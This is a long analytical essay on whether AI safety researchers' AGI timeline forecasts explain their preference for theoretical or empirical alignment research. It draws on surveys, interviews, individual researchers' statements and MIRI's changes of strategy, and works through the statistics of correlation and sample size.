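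Respondents who discounted the future more steeply (a higher k) tended to see more promise in theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio interpreted this to mean that steep discounters feel less urgency about alignment.

The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because impatient people might dislike theory for taking so long to produce results. The simple model predicts this. Someone with a median timeline of fifteen years values theory at 1.89 and experiments at 0.91. If that person also takes 10% off the value of a result for each year of waiting, theory falls to 0.66 and experiments to 0.74, so experiments become more valuable. In the model, discounting the future has the same effect as expecting AI sooner. If we treated impatience as a stand-in for a short timeline, AE Studio's correlation would count against the common story.

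We shouldn't treat how steeply people discount the future as a measure of their AI timelines, because a patient person can expect AGI in 2030 and an impatient one in 2060. AE Studio also presents no data on how urgent steep discounters think alignment is.

The correlation may also be a fluke. The write-up mentions at least twelve trait scores: five for personality, three for moral outlook, and one each for risk-taking, discounting, self-control and concern for others in relationships. Pairing each with the four broad groups of research directions gives 48 correlations. If traits and research preferences were unrelated and the tests were independent, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The tests aren't independent, so this figure is rough. The simplest correction for 48 tests would require a p-value of about 0.001 or lower, which with 125 people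 means a correlation of at least about 0.29. AE Studio called the project exploratory and encouraged narrower follow-up studies.

Even if the relationship is real, its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.35, so discounting might explain anywhere from almost none to about 12% of the variation in support for theory, with a best estimate of under 4%. AE Studio also predicted respondents' views on alignment better than chance from their combined personality and moral scores, so other traits are worth examining too.

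### AI safety leaders in 2026

A more recent survey has a much better timeline question. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead or shape work on existential risk, asked attendees by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopted it. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers.

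The median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Twenty-two percent of respondents thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only work done on a computer. One of them expected robots to take longer and put the difference at one to three years.

The organisers also asked for the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. People with later AGI dates tended to give lower risks, with a correlation of −0.25, so the two answers share about 6% of their variation. With 59 people, the 95% interval is about −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero.

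Timelines were also associated with views about where resources should go. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards wanting the community working on existential risk to put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned towards less. The later group's answers brought the overall average to −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly in favour of less. But 73% of all respondents wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

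This links timelines to preferences about which problem to fund. But two people could agree that misaligned AI deserves more money and still disagree about whether to spend it on proofs or experiments. The organisers also asked people to choose up to three of fourteen fields of work that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy. The question didn't divide technical research by method.

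Timelines might not explain the link either. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more existential risk, which is itself a reason to want more spent on preventing it. To separate the two, we would have to compare people who estimate the same risk but expect AGI at different dates. With only 59 people, those groups would be very small.

One commenter on the results objected to the sample, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, and then presented a poll of them as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed several groups with other outlooks, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause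 in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the groups on that list were decently represented.

The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views but thought the critic exaggerated the influence of the memos. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, many people had considered these questions long before the event, and many had probably filled in the survey before reading anything. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the answers were sincere, but the sample was still skewed towards people with certain views.

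The critic also found the question about resources confusing. Some respondents might have imagined a bigger budget and voted for more of everything. Others might have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another. A person who thinks misaligned AI is very important but already well funded could answer "more" on the first reading and "less" on the second. If people with short timelines were more likely to imagine a bigger budget, the difference between the two groups could come partly from how they read the question.

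### Surveys that ask about only one side

Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 have good data on one half of the question. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) has the most detailed data on research preferences. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of subsets of 105 technical research areas on a five-point scale. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to score how promising each area was.

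Practical work on evaluation and monitoring did best and theory mostly did badly, much as in the AE Studio survey. But some kinds of theory did much worse than others:

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
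| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

Decision theory and embedded agency (how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about) are typical topics in agent foundations, and both ranked in the lower half. The lowest-ranked area was the mathematics of how neural networks learn, which is theoretical work on prosaic AI. Respondents rated agent foundations clearly higher than this area, and pooling them all as "theory" would hide this difference. However, only three people rated the lowest-ranked area, and respondents chose to rate areas they knew about, so the table compares the opinions of different experts.

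The definition of tractability allows only two years, which puts slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Decision theory scores 0.30 points below control on importance, which has no deadline, and 1.05 points below it on tractability. A person who expects AGI in 2060 could think decision theory is the best use of the next thirty years and still rate it as intractable on this definition. The two-year limit makes sense for helping funders decide what to do soon, but it gives every respondent the same short horizon. The background questions cover expertise, job and experience, but not when respondents expect AGI, so the results can't show whether the people with short timelines were the ones who rated theory as less tractable.

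*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Some bear on timelines, including that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it, but none concerns alignment methods.

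On average, AI safety researchers disagreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, scoring 1.86 out of 5 compared with 3.18 for academics. They were also more inclined to think that existing paradigms could produce AGI, scoring 3.57 compared with 2.40. This is what we would expect if short timelines go with assuming prosaic AI, the more direct of the two links in the common story. But the evidence is weak, partly because the first statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone can think that AGI is far away and still worth worrying about. Probably only seven safety researchers answered, too, since all nine of their averages match multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places.

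Field asked when people should build AGI, offering answers such as "never", "eventually, but not soon" and "as fast as possible". These answers can't be treated as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since someone may want a long delay precisely because they expect AGI soon.

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on alignment controversies. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* contains fifteen statements, none about when AGI will arrive. Respondents were to consider roughly the next two years unless a statement specified otherwise. The statement closest to a choice of method was that understanding how language models learn is underrated compared with work on instilling specific behaviours. That comparison is useful, but both kinds of work concern today's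 models and can involve experiments.

The second round received 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement, and a panel of fourteen researchers answered most of the same questions. A reader pointed out that about five of the fourteen seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds. CaML agreed that it should say this more prominently. Another reader thought the statements were too vague to answer, because "post-AGI" could describe the present or a time that never comes, depending on the definition. CaML replied that more precise questions might put people off.

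*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked in its first round whether people agreed that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Michael Dickens objected that no current approach would work and that a successful one would look completely different. Brazilek answered that Dickens should then disagree with the statement, as should anyone who thought the later stages of training were enough. Those who disagree would therefore include both people who assume prosaic AI and people who reject it, and adding a timeline question to the poll wouldn't help to separate them.

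### How many people a survey needs, and how different they must be

A survey that asked good questions about both timelines and research preferences could still miss a real link between them if everyone in the sample had a similar timeline. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height predicts basketball performance less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, than it would across the whole population.

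The leaders' survey probably has this problem. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety, as a commenter on the survey pointed out, and still less likely to become leaders in it. Half of the leaders' dates fell within a five-year span. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys asked about different events, which explains some of the difference in spread but surely not most of it.

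If the standard deviation of timelines in the sample is u times its value in the wider population, and the correlation in that population is r, then the correlation in the sample is

u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

This assumes that the relationship is linear and equally noisy at all timeline lengths. Suppose that across everyone who might do alignment research, timelines have a standard deviation of fifteen years and a correlation of 0.4 with support for theory. In a sample with a standard deviation of five years, u is one third and the correlation falls to 0.14. Each extra year would matter just as much to a person's preferences, but people's timelines would differ by fewer years.

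Whether this is a defect depends on what we want to know. If the whole field has similar timelines, 0.14 is the right figure for a funder guessing what a researcher in that field prefers. It would be misleading only if the sample had a narrower range of timelines than the field does, or if someone used it to predict the effect of a twenty-year change in a researcher's forecast. AE Studio's discounting result has a similar limitation, because nearly all its respondents were very patient. The relationship might be stronger in a more varied group.

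Small samples make weak correlations hard to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 if the correlation is real. For a true correlation r, the number of people needed is roughly

3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

When r is 0.2, z is about 0.203 and the answer is 194 people. Here is how the two existing samples compare:

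| True correlation | People needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 125 people | Chance of detection with 59 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 61% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 93% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 47 | over 99% | 89% |

Even with a correlation of 0.2, a fair number of people could be choosing their research based on their timelines. In the invented survey of twenty researchers, four in ten chose their method based on their timeline, the rest were evenly split, and the correlation was 0.4. If two in ten had chosen that way, the correlation would have been 0.2. A survey of 59 people would fail to detect a correlation that small about two times in three.

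When range restriction reduces a correlation from 0.4 to 0.14, the number of people needed to detect it rises from 47 to about 377. Imprecise questions also weaken correlations. If each answer is 70% reliable, meaning that 30% of the variation in it is noise, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.21, and the number needed rises from 85 to about 176. A single item on a five-point scale could easily be that noisy.

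Small samples can also make correlations look too strong. With 125 people, a correlation must be about 0.18 or more to be statistically significant, and AE Studio's 0.19 is just above that. If the true correlation were 0.1, any significant result would be an overestimate, and people tend to publish significant results.

Testing whether timelines matter independently of factors such as mathematical training would take an even larger sample. Suppose timelines and support for theory have a correlation of 0.2, but half of it comes from mathematical training. Among people with the same training, the correlation would be about 0.1, and detecting it would take nearly 800 people.

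Surveying the same people twice would partly solve this problem. If a mathematician's forecast and her view of theory both changed between 2024 and 2026, her training would be unlikely to explain the changes, because it stayed the same. People outside AE Studio can't run such a follow-up with its data, because they can't match the anonymous published answers to new ones.

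## Interviews and individual researchers' stated positions

Surveys mostly record what people believe and prefer, but interviewers can also ask why. Those reasons are relevant because the common story is that people's beliefs about timelines cause them to favour particular kinds of alignment research.

### Seventeen interviews about dates and research directions

Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews he held with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked for a range of dates for the first human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. He also asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk.

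The same people were asked both of the questions we need, but McLean's text doesn't connect their answers. He put the dates in a chart, mostly grouped the research preferences by theme, and didn't examine whether people who gave earlier dates preferred different research. Daniel Filan, then a PhD student who ran an AI safety podcast, is the only interviewee whose date he gives in words. Filan thought human-level AI was possible within ten years, and that it would be pretty weird if it were more than a hundred years away. McLean doesn't report which research direction Filan favoured, so we can't compare his views on the two questions either.

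A proper comparison would also have to account for when each person spoke. Twelve of the interviews took place in January or February 2024, but one took place in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. A difference between two people's timelines could partly reflect what happened between their interviews.

McLean's results are clearer on what kind of AI people expected. Seven said, roughly, that the first human-level AI would resemble current language models, with some changes to their design and training, plus extra software for making and carrying out plans. Four leaned towards something quite different. The other six may not have discussed it, since McLean didn't cover every topic with everyone.

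Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR AI, was among the doubters. He pointed out that developers might run out of training data before larger language models reached human level. Filan recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models.

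Two of the seven thought that researchers should focus on the current kind of AI, however likely it is to lead to human-level AI. People can study language models now, but they can't experiment on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, or predict how to prepare for it. McLean compares this to watching out for a truck heading towards you, even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you.

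This reason for favouring prosaic alignment doesn't depend on a forecast. Suppose today's techniques lead to human-level AI with probability q, and work on current models has a value of 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Work aimed at other kinds of AI has a value of b if one of those arrives instead. Working on current models is then the better choice whenever q is greater than (1 − q) × b. If q is only 20%, this holds as long as b is below 0.25, and these two interviewees apparently think b is close to zero. People who work on agent foundations, which is meant to hold for any kind of AI, would dispute that. A short timeline might raise q, but q hardly affects the choice when b is close to zero.

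Doubts about today's models didn't necessarily lead people to theory, either. Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both doubted that today's designs were enough but still favoured empirical work, so researchers can prefer experiments without assuming prosaic AI. Gleave wanted more research on making AI systems robust against attack and didn't find long, abstract investigations particularly compelling, though he warned that the field could swing too far the other way. Greenblatt thought that transformative models might need to reason in something other than language, yet he favoured more tests of how models behave and more work on control.

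### The reasons people gave

Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Four people were excited about black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four wanted more governance research or technical work to support it. No theoretical programme had comparable support. McLean lists singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, only among the honourable mentions.

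Ajeya Cotra came closest to giving a timeline as a reason. In January 2024, when she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety, she said that black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what people need, and that interpretability might provide 100% if researchers made breakthroughs, "but I don't think we necessarily have the time". If we take these figures literally and evaluations deliver the full 85%, interpretability is the better choice only if its chance of succeeding in time is above 85%.

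Cotra's reasoning follows the common story, in which a quick, partial method is preferable to a slow, ambitious one, but both of her options are empirical. A survey that only compared theory with experiments would have put her in the same category whichever she chose, so it would have missed how time affected her choice.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic preferred empirical work for a different reason. By February 2024, he thought the best work was "all empirical", because models had become much smarter, which made good experiments much easier. He said empirical work had looked far less promising three or four years earlier. He defended the earlier theoretical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arguing that its researchers had no highly capable, general-purpose models to experiment on.

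Better models could change someone's choice of method without changing their timeline. In the worked example, a person with a ten-year median should do theory. If better models double the payoff of experiments, the flip point, below which experiments are the better choice, rises from about five years to almost fourteen, and the same person should switch to experiments. Better models also lead many people to expect AGI sooner, so they may confound the relationship between timelines and choice of method. In his explanation, Hubinger mentions the models but not when he expects AGI.

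Other interviewees thought theory had a poor record. Nine of the 17 complained that people had relied too much on theoretical arguments about AI risk, and four extended the complaint to alignment research, mainly past research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a research scientist at FAR AI, thought that theory-only projects had not worked well and that current ones would not either. His examples were Wentworth's research, parts of singular learning theory, and infra-Bayesianism, an approach to reasoning under uncertainty associated with Vanessa Kosoy. Someone who rejects theory on these grounds would have little reason to take it up even if they learned that AGI was fifty years away.

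Two more answers show why it's hard to infer a researcher's preferred method from their timeline. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wanted a fundamental science of what AI systems value. He mostly declined to say how it would help, on the grounds that nobody can predict how discoveries will be useful. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly, so he thought the field should try to gain enough time for researchers to test approaches until they found one that works. He took the shortage of time as a reason to favour governance, not a particular technical method.

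Of the reasons McLean reports for preferring one kind of technical research to another, only Cotra's therefore clearly depends on how much time is left. This counts somewhat against the common story. But McLean asked people how their preferred research would reduce risk, not whether they would prefer something else if they had more time. People who took short timelines for granted might not have thought to mention them.

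### Missing theorists

McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. He considered this a particular problem because many of his interviewees criticised the institute. It also means we can't use his interviews to find out what distinguishes theorists from experimenters, because the sample includes hardly any theorists. Even if we had every interviewee's timeline forecast, we would mostly learn how forecasts vary among people who prefer empirical or governance work.

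McLean said that the people he interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* weren't necessarily a representative sample. In a comment on the introduction, one reader argued that he had interviewed too many people from the leading AI companies, Open Philanthropy and groups close to it. The reader also thought that too many interviewees focused on technical research, and that such people are more likely to prefer empirical work to conceptual work. Another commenter replied that it probably doesn't make sense to talk about a representative sample of the field. Such a sample could, for instance, count everyone who has ever worked on AI safety equally, or give more weight to people with more influence.

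A study could test whether timelines and methods are related without a representative sample. It could recruit equal numbers of theorists and experimenters, then compare their forecasts. This would overrepresent theorists, but it would make much more efficient use of a small number of interviews.

### What Gates's interviews can tell us

Vael Gates interviewed a larger group, 97 machine learning researchers, in February and March 2022. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. At some point in the conversation, 75% said people would eventually develop AGI, a term defined only loosely in the interviews. Of these, 32% expected it within fifty years, 40% in fifty to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer.

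Gates also asked interviewees about two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited. People who accepted either argument were quite likely to believe AGI would happen. People who believed AGI would happen were also more likely to accept the arguments, but this tendency was weaker.

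These results don't show which alignment methods people prefer. Gates asked whether alignment is a real problem, not how to study it. Most of the 97 probably had no opinion on methods, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The date ranges are also too wide. In the versions of the worked example so far, the flip point lies between one and fifteen years, so the group expecting AGI within fifty years would include people on both sides of it.

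The interviews are more informative about who might enter the field. People who expected AGI later were less interested in working on alignment, and the few who already worked on the safety of advanced AI all expected AGI within fifty years. The strength of this pattern is uncertain because Gates tended not to ask about interest in alignment work when people rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen. The pattern fits the narrow range of timelines in the 2026 leaders' survey. If people with very long timelines seldom take up alignment research, few of them ever choose between theory and experiments.

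Gates's results also provide a weak test of the idea that working with AI models makes people expect AGI sooner. After the analysts had assigned each person a single answer, none of the dozen or so researchers in natural language processing expected AGI within fifty years, compared with 28% of the 25 researchers in deep learning. By 2022, people in natural language processing worked extensively with language models, so this familiarity evidently hadn't given them short timelines. But the groups were small, and one person had labelled most of the answers without anyone checking them systematically. The groups compared were also general fields of machine learning, not kinds of alignment research.

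### People with both views on record

Public statements could link a person's timeline to their view about methods, which McLean's text does not do, if the person stated both at around the same time. The table below divides timelines at five years, roughly the flip point in the worked example.

| | Mainly empirical | Mainly theoretical |
|---|---|---|
| **Median under five years** | No one placed | John Wentworth, 2025, but only as a plan for what to do if timelines are short |
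| **Median of five years or more** | No one placed | John Wentworth, December 2021 (median of ten to fifteen years) and late 2024 (about ten years in the scenario he thought likelier) |

An empty cell doesn't mean that nobody holds that combination of views. Some people with short timelines surely run experiments. To place researchers such as Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Leike or David Dalrymple (davidad) in the table, we would need two dated statements from each, one on timelines and one on the research they favour.

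Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that he didn't have really long timelines, and that "mostly timelines just aren't that relevant". He would change strategy a lot only if AGI were no more than 18 to 24 months away. He thought the field was so confused about what agency and alignment are that even partial progress in understanding them was worth far more than extra effort on anything else.

He estimated that people would need 18 to 24 months to build the best system they could from whatever they understood by then. He expected the work itself to take less than a year, but allowed extra time for delays and testing. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months on algorithms for identifying the abstractions that a neural network uses, then concentrated on applying them to interpretability. So a short enough timeline would have moved him towards more practical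 work.

A survey in 2021 would have recorded Wentworth as a theorist with a fairly long timeline, as the common story predicts. But his timeline mostly doesn't explain his choice, because by his own rule he would have made the same one with a median of five years. For the flip point in the worked example to fall to two years, theory would have to be worth sixteen times as much as experiments instead of three times. Wentworth gave no such number, though sixteen would roughly fit his phrase "far more".

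By late 2024, his forecast had come to depend on whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 would improve themselves without human help. He thought it more likely than not that they would fail, in which case AGI was probably about ten years away. If they succeeded, AGI was more like two to three years away. Under his earlier rule, the faster scenario would have left him at most 18 months before he had to change strategy, and possibly no time at all.

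Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, still intended to work mainly on foundational questions "until very late in the game". He accepted that if timelines are short, people will have to give some of the work to AI systems. But he expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because people will need to distinguish real progress from worthless output that looks like progress. This case for theory differs somewhat from Nesov's argument about handing unfinished theory to AI, because the theory helps people judge the AI's research even if no AI ever completes the theory.

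In practice, Wentworth's work has sometimes looked less theoretical. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his collaborator spent three or four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor, hoping users' reactions would show how well it worked. It didn't work very well, and they later thought the project had been a pretty major mistake because they had learned so little from it. Someone who classified researchers by their current project might have counted him as empirical in January 2024 and theoretical by the summer, though he hadn't attributed either change to a new forecast.

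*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, illustrates a problem with measuring researchers' timelines. Demski said that his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. He had recently leaned towards the shorter end, partly because of o1 and *AI 2027*. A single survey answer from Demski would therefore partly reflect his recent conversations.

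Demski is best known for his work on agent foundations, but he isn't in the table because that reputation doesn't show what he thought about methods at a particular date. If his forecast moved between decades and less than ten years several times while he kept doing the same research, that would be better evidence against the common story than a single comparison between two people.

For several other researchers, we have only half of what the table requires. Cotra, Hubinger and Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and called the field "big if true", would go in the empirical column based on what they told McLean in early 2024. But McLean's text doesn't give a date for AGI from any of them, so we can't choose a row. David Manheim's account of why Eliezer Yudkowsky lost hope in agent foundations sounds very like the common story, but it is second-hand and gives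 no date for AGI, and giving up on theory isn't the same as coming to favour experiments.

The table can show that someone holds a combination of views and what reasons they give for it. Wentworth's case shows that a researcher can work on theory without expecting a long wait for AGI. It is weaker evidence about what theorists do when they think time is short, because his clearest statement on that describes what he plans to do. Others can check whether he follows the plan. If he comes to think that AGI is a year away and continues working on foundational theory, his stated rule was not the reason he stayed in theory.

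A table like this cannot show how common each combination of views is, however many names it contains. People with an unexpected combination have more reason to explain themselves in public, as Wentworth did when he answered the question about his timelines. Suppose that 10% of researchers hold views that conflict with the common story, and that they are five times as likely as everyone else to publish an explanation. They would then write about 36% of the published explanations, and counting names would make exceptions look more than three times as common as they are.

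## Organisations that changed research direction and the reasons they gave

A researcher's public statements rarely show what that person would have done with a different forecast. We can come closer to testing this with an organisation that publishes its strategy every few years, because its forecast changes while many of its other traits stay the same.

Changes in staff, budget or leadership can also lead an organisation to change research direction. Organisations report their own reasons, usually in posts that donors and job applicants will read. They may exaggerate the influence of timelines because it is less embarrassing to say that a project ran out of time than to admit that the idea behind it was wrong.

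MIRI has left the fullest record of its changes in direction. Between 2017 and 2024 it moved from agent foundations to a secretive software programme, and then to campaigning for an international halt to AI development. Its leaders discussed timelines at most of these steps. It had changed course earlier for other reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its main research focus from 2013.

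### A second research programme, 2017 to 2018

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely. They cited growing investment in AI, signs that AI groups could make money, and the success of AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. Research staff disagreed with each other, but on average they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by then.

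MIRI explained that shorter timelines affected its research because they change which lines of work are likely to pay off before AGI arrives and make it more likely that AGI will resemble present-day machine learning. The first reason is the argument from completion times, and the second links short timelines to prosaic alignment. Few organisations have explained so plainly why timelines would affect their choice of research.

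The institute then began exploring new research directions, which it kept private, and advertised for software engineers to build and test ideas quickly. It also continued its work on agent foundations.

The revision looks too small to explain a complete change of method, because a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035 suggests a median at least eighteen years away, longer than any flip point in the worked example so far. But MIRI was adding a programme to its existing work, and a modest change in forecast can be a good reason to spread effort more widely.

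The order of events also suggests timelines were only part of the cause. MIRI had announced a machine learning research agenda in August 2016, before it revised its timelines, and it said it had already been moving in both directions that the new timelines favoured. The revision made it move faster and with more confidence. MIRI (2017) told donors that as early as 2015 it had discussed branching out into several research programmes once it could support a larger team. It then went ahead because its view of the strategic landscape had changed.

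In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) gave a fuller list of reasons. The new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the institute had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. The institute also had more money, and speed mattered because many staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. But the idea was older than the new forecast, since one researcher, Benya Fallenstein, had begun the predecessor of this work about three years earlier.

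The programme is hard to classify as either theory or experiment. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, mostly in the programming language Haskell, but they didn't run experiments on existing AI models. They wanted what Soares called deconfusion, or being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He told applicants that anyone uninterested in MIRI's earlier theory would probably not enjoy the new work either.

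MIRI's research was not prosaic, since one of its main aims was to find a new basis for optimisation to replace gradient descent. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting them in small steps to reduce their errors. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align in practice. MIRI had said that short timelines made AGI more likely to resemble current systems, but it then put much of its effort into an alternative to those systems. Its view of what makes alignment hard evidently outweighed that part of its argument about timelines.

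Timelines also affected the decision to keep results private. Soares worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems. If AGI was very close, there would be little time for that to happen, so secrecy would matter less. But staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close, so he planned for the full range of possible timelines.

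### Giving up on the new programme, 2020

Three years later Soares said that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said that part of the reason was a sense that they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He argued that with a deadline it was better to abandon slow work and look for something with a real chance.

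This is a timeline argument, but the main change was in the estimate of how long the research would take. Soares gave no new date for AGI. In the worked example, someone with a median AGI forecast of eight years values theory at 1.26 and experiments at 0.84. If that person learns that the theory will take twenty years instead of ten, its value falls to 0.53 and experiments become the better choice. If a survey recorded the person's median but not their estimate of research time, their preference would appear to change without any change in their forecast.

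However, the institute didn't turn to experiments on current models. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals from the rest of the field and said their next directions probably wouldn't resemble the popular ones. Some of the staff on the programme left, some tried to rescue it, and others explored different ideas.

Meanwhile, other researchers at or associated with MIRI, whose leaders thought time was limited, were doing quite different kinds of work. Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, while Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them prosaic.

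The pandemic may have contributed to the timing. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work to rural areas, where researchers lived and worked in small groups. They reported that this shortened feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction. MIRI counted dropping its 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. The programme had been going slowly for some time, so the new arrangements probably helped MIRI admit failure sooner.

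### What Yudkowsky said about the time left

David Manheim's account of Yudkowsky's views is easier to reduce to a claim about dates than Yudkowsky's own remarks are. The longest set of those remarks is in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat in September 2021.

When a participant asked whether his pessimism came mainly from technical difficulties or coordination problems, he replied, "Technical difficulties." He thought that even if a few well-coordinated projects had two years before anyone else could build AGI, they wouldn't be able to align a system powerful enough to stop the next group. Asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on, he first said he didn't know.

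One participant argued that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky said that he valued small steps taken over decades just as much, but suspected that this person had longer timelines and thought alignment less difficult than he did. He treated their disagreement about research as partly about timelines, but gave equal weight to difficulty.

Yudkowsky complained most directly about lateness when discussing empirical work, saying that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, was "going to get far too little done far too late", though he considered Olah exceptional for working on anything important at all. He was kinder about the search for foundational ideas. He thought Paul Christiano's were all wrong, but said that something might go right if the field had ten more people like Christiano. The shortage of time had therefore made Yudkowsky more pessimistic about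 both kinds of research, but had not led him to prefer experiments.

In the same chat, Yudkowsky rejected a formal approach because of the kind of AI it assumed. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had proposed allowing only systems whose safe behaviour people could prove mathematically. Yudkowsky asked whether Omohundro was picturing AGI "that gets developed 70 years from now" under completely different paradigms. He thought nobody could prove anything useful about the intentions of a system made of vast arrays of unexplained numbers.

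Short timelines were only part of Yudkowsky's objection to Omohundro's plan, which on his view would have failed even with seventy years to work on it. His argument resembles the common one, in which a short timeline implies that AI will be built with today's techniques, and those techniques rule out a branch of theory. But he also said that proofs would fall short even if AI were built in a more legible way, because they would cover the system's internal description of the world, and someone would still have to show that the description matched what people cared about.

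Yudkowsky gives no forecast in the chat. Timelines hadn't come up much in the conversation, so when MIRI published the transcript, it added context from Soares, who put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. That figure is compatible with a wait of many years, and Soares said he could imagine two, ten or twenty. Such a loose deadline suggests that the confident rejection of nearly everyone's research rested mainly on how hard alignment seemed, not on how soon AGI would arrive.

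### From research to policy, 2023 to 2024

During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities and ranked technical research third. It explained in a January 2024 strategy update that it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

This time MIRI gave figures for its timelines. In autumn 2023 it had polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, as defined in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most respondents said less than ten years, and one said 52. MIRI thought AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer thought it likely to take thirty years or more.

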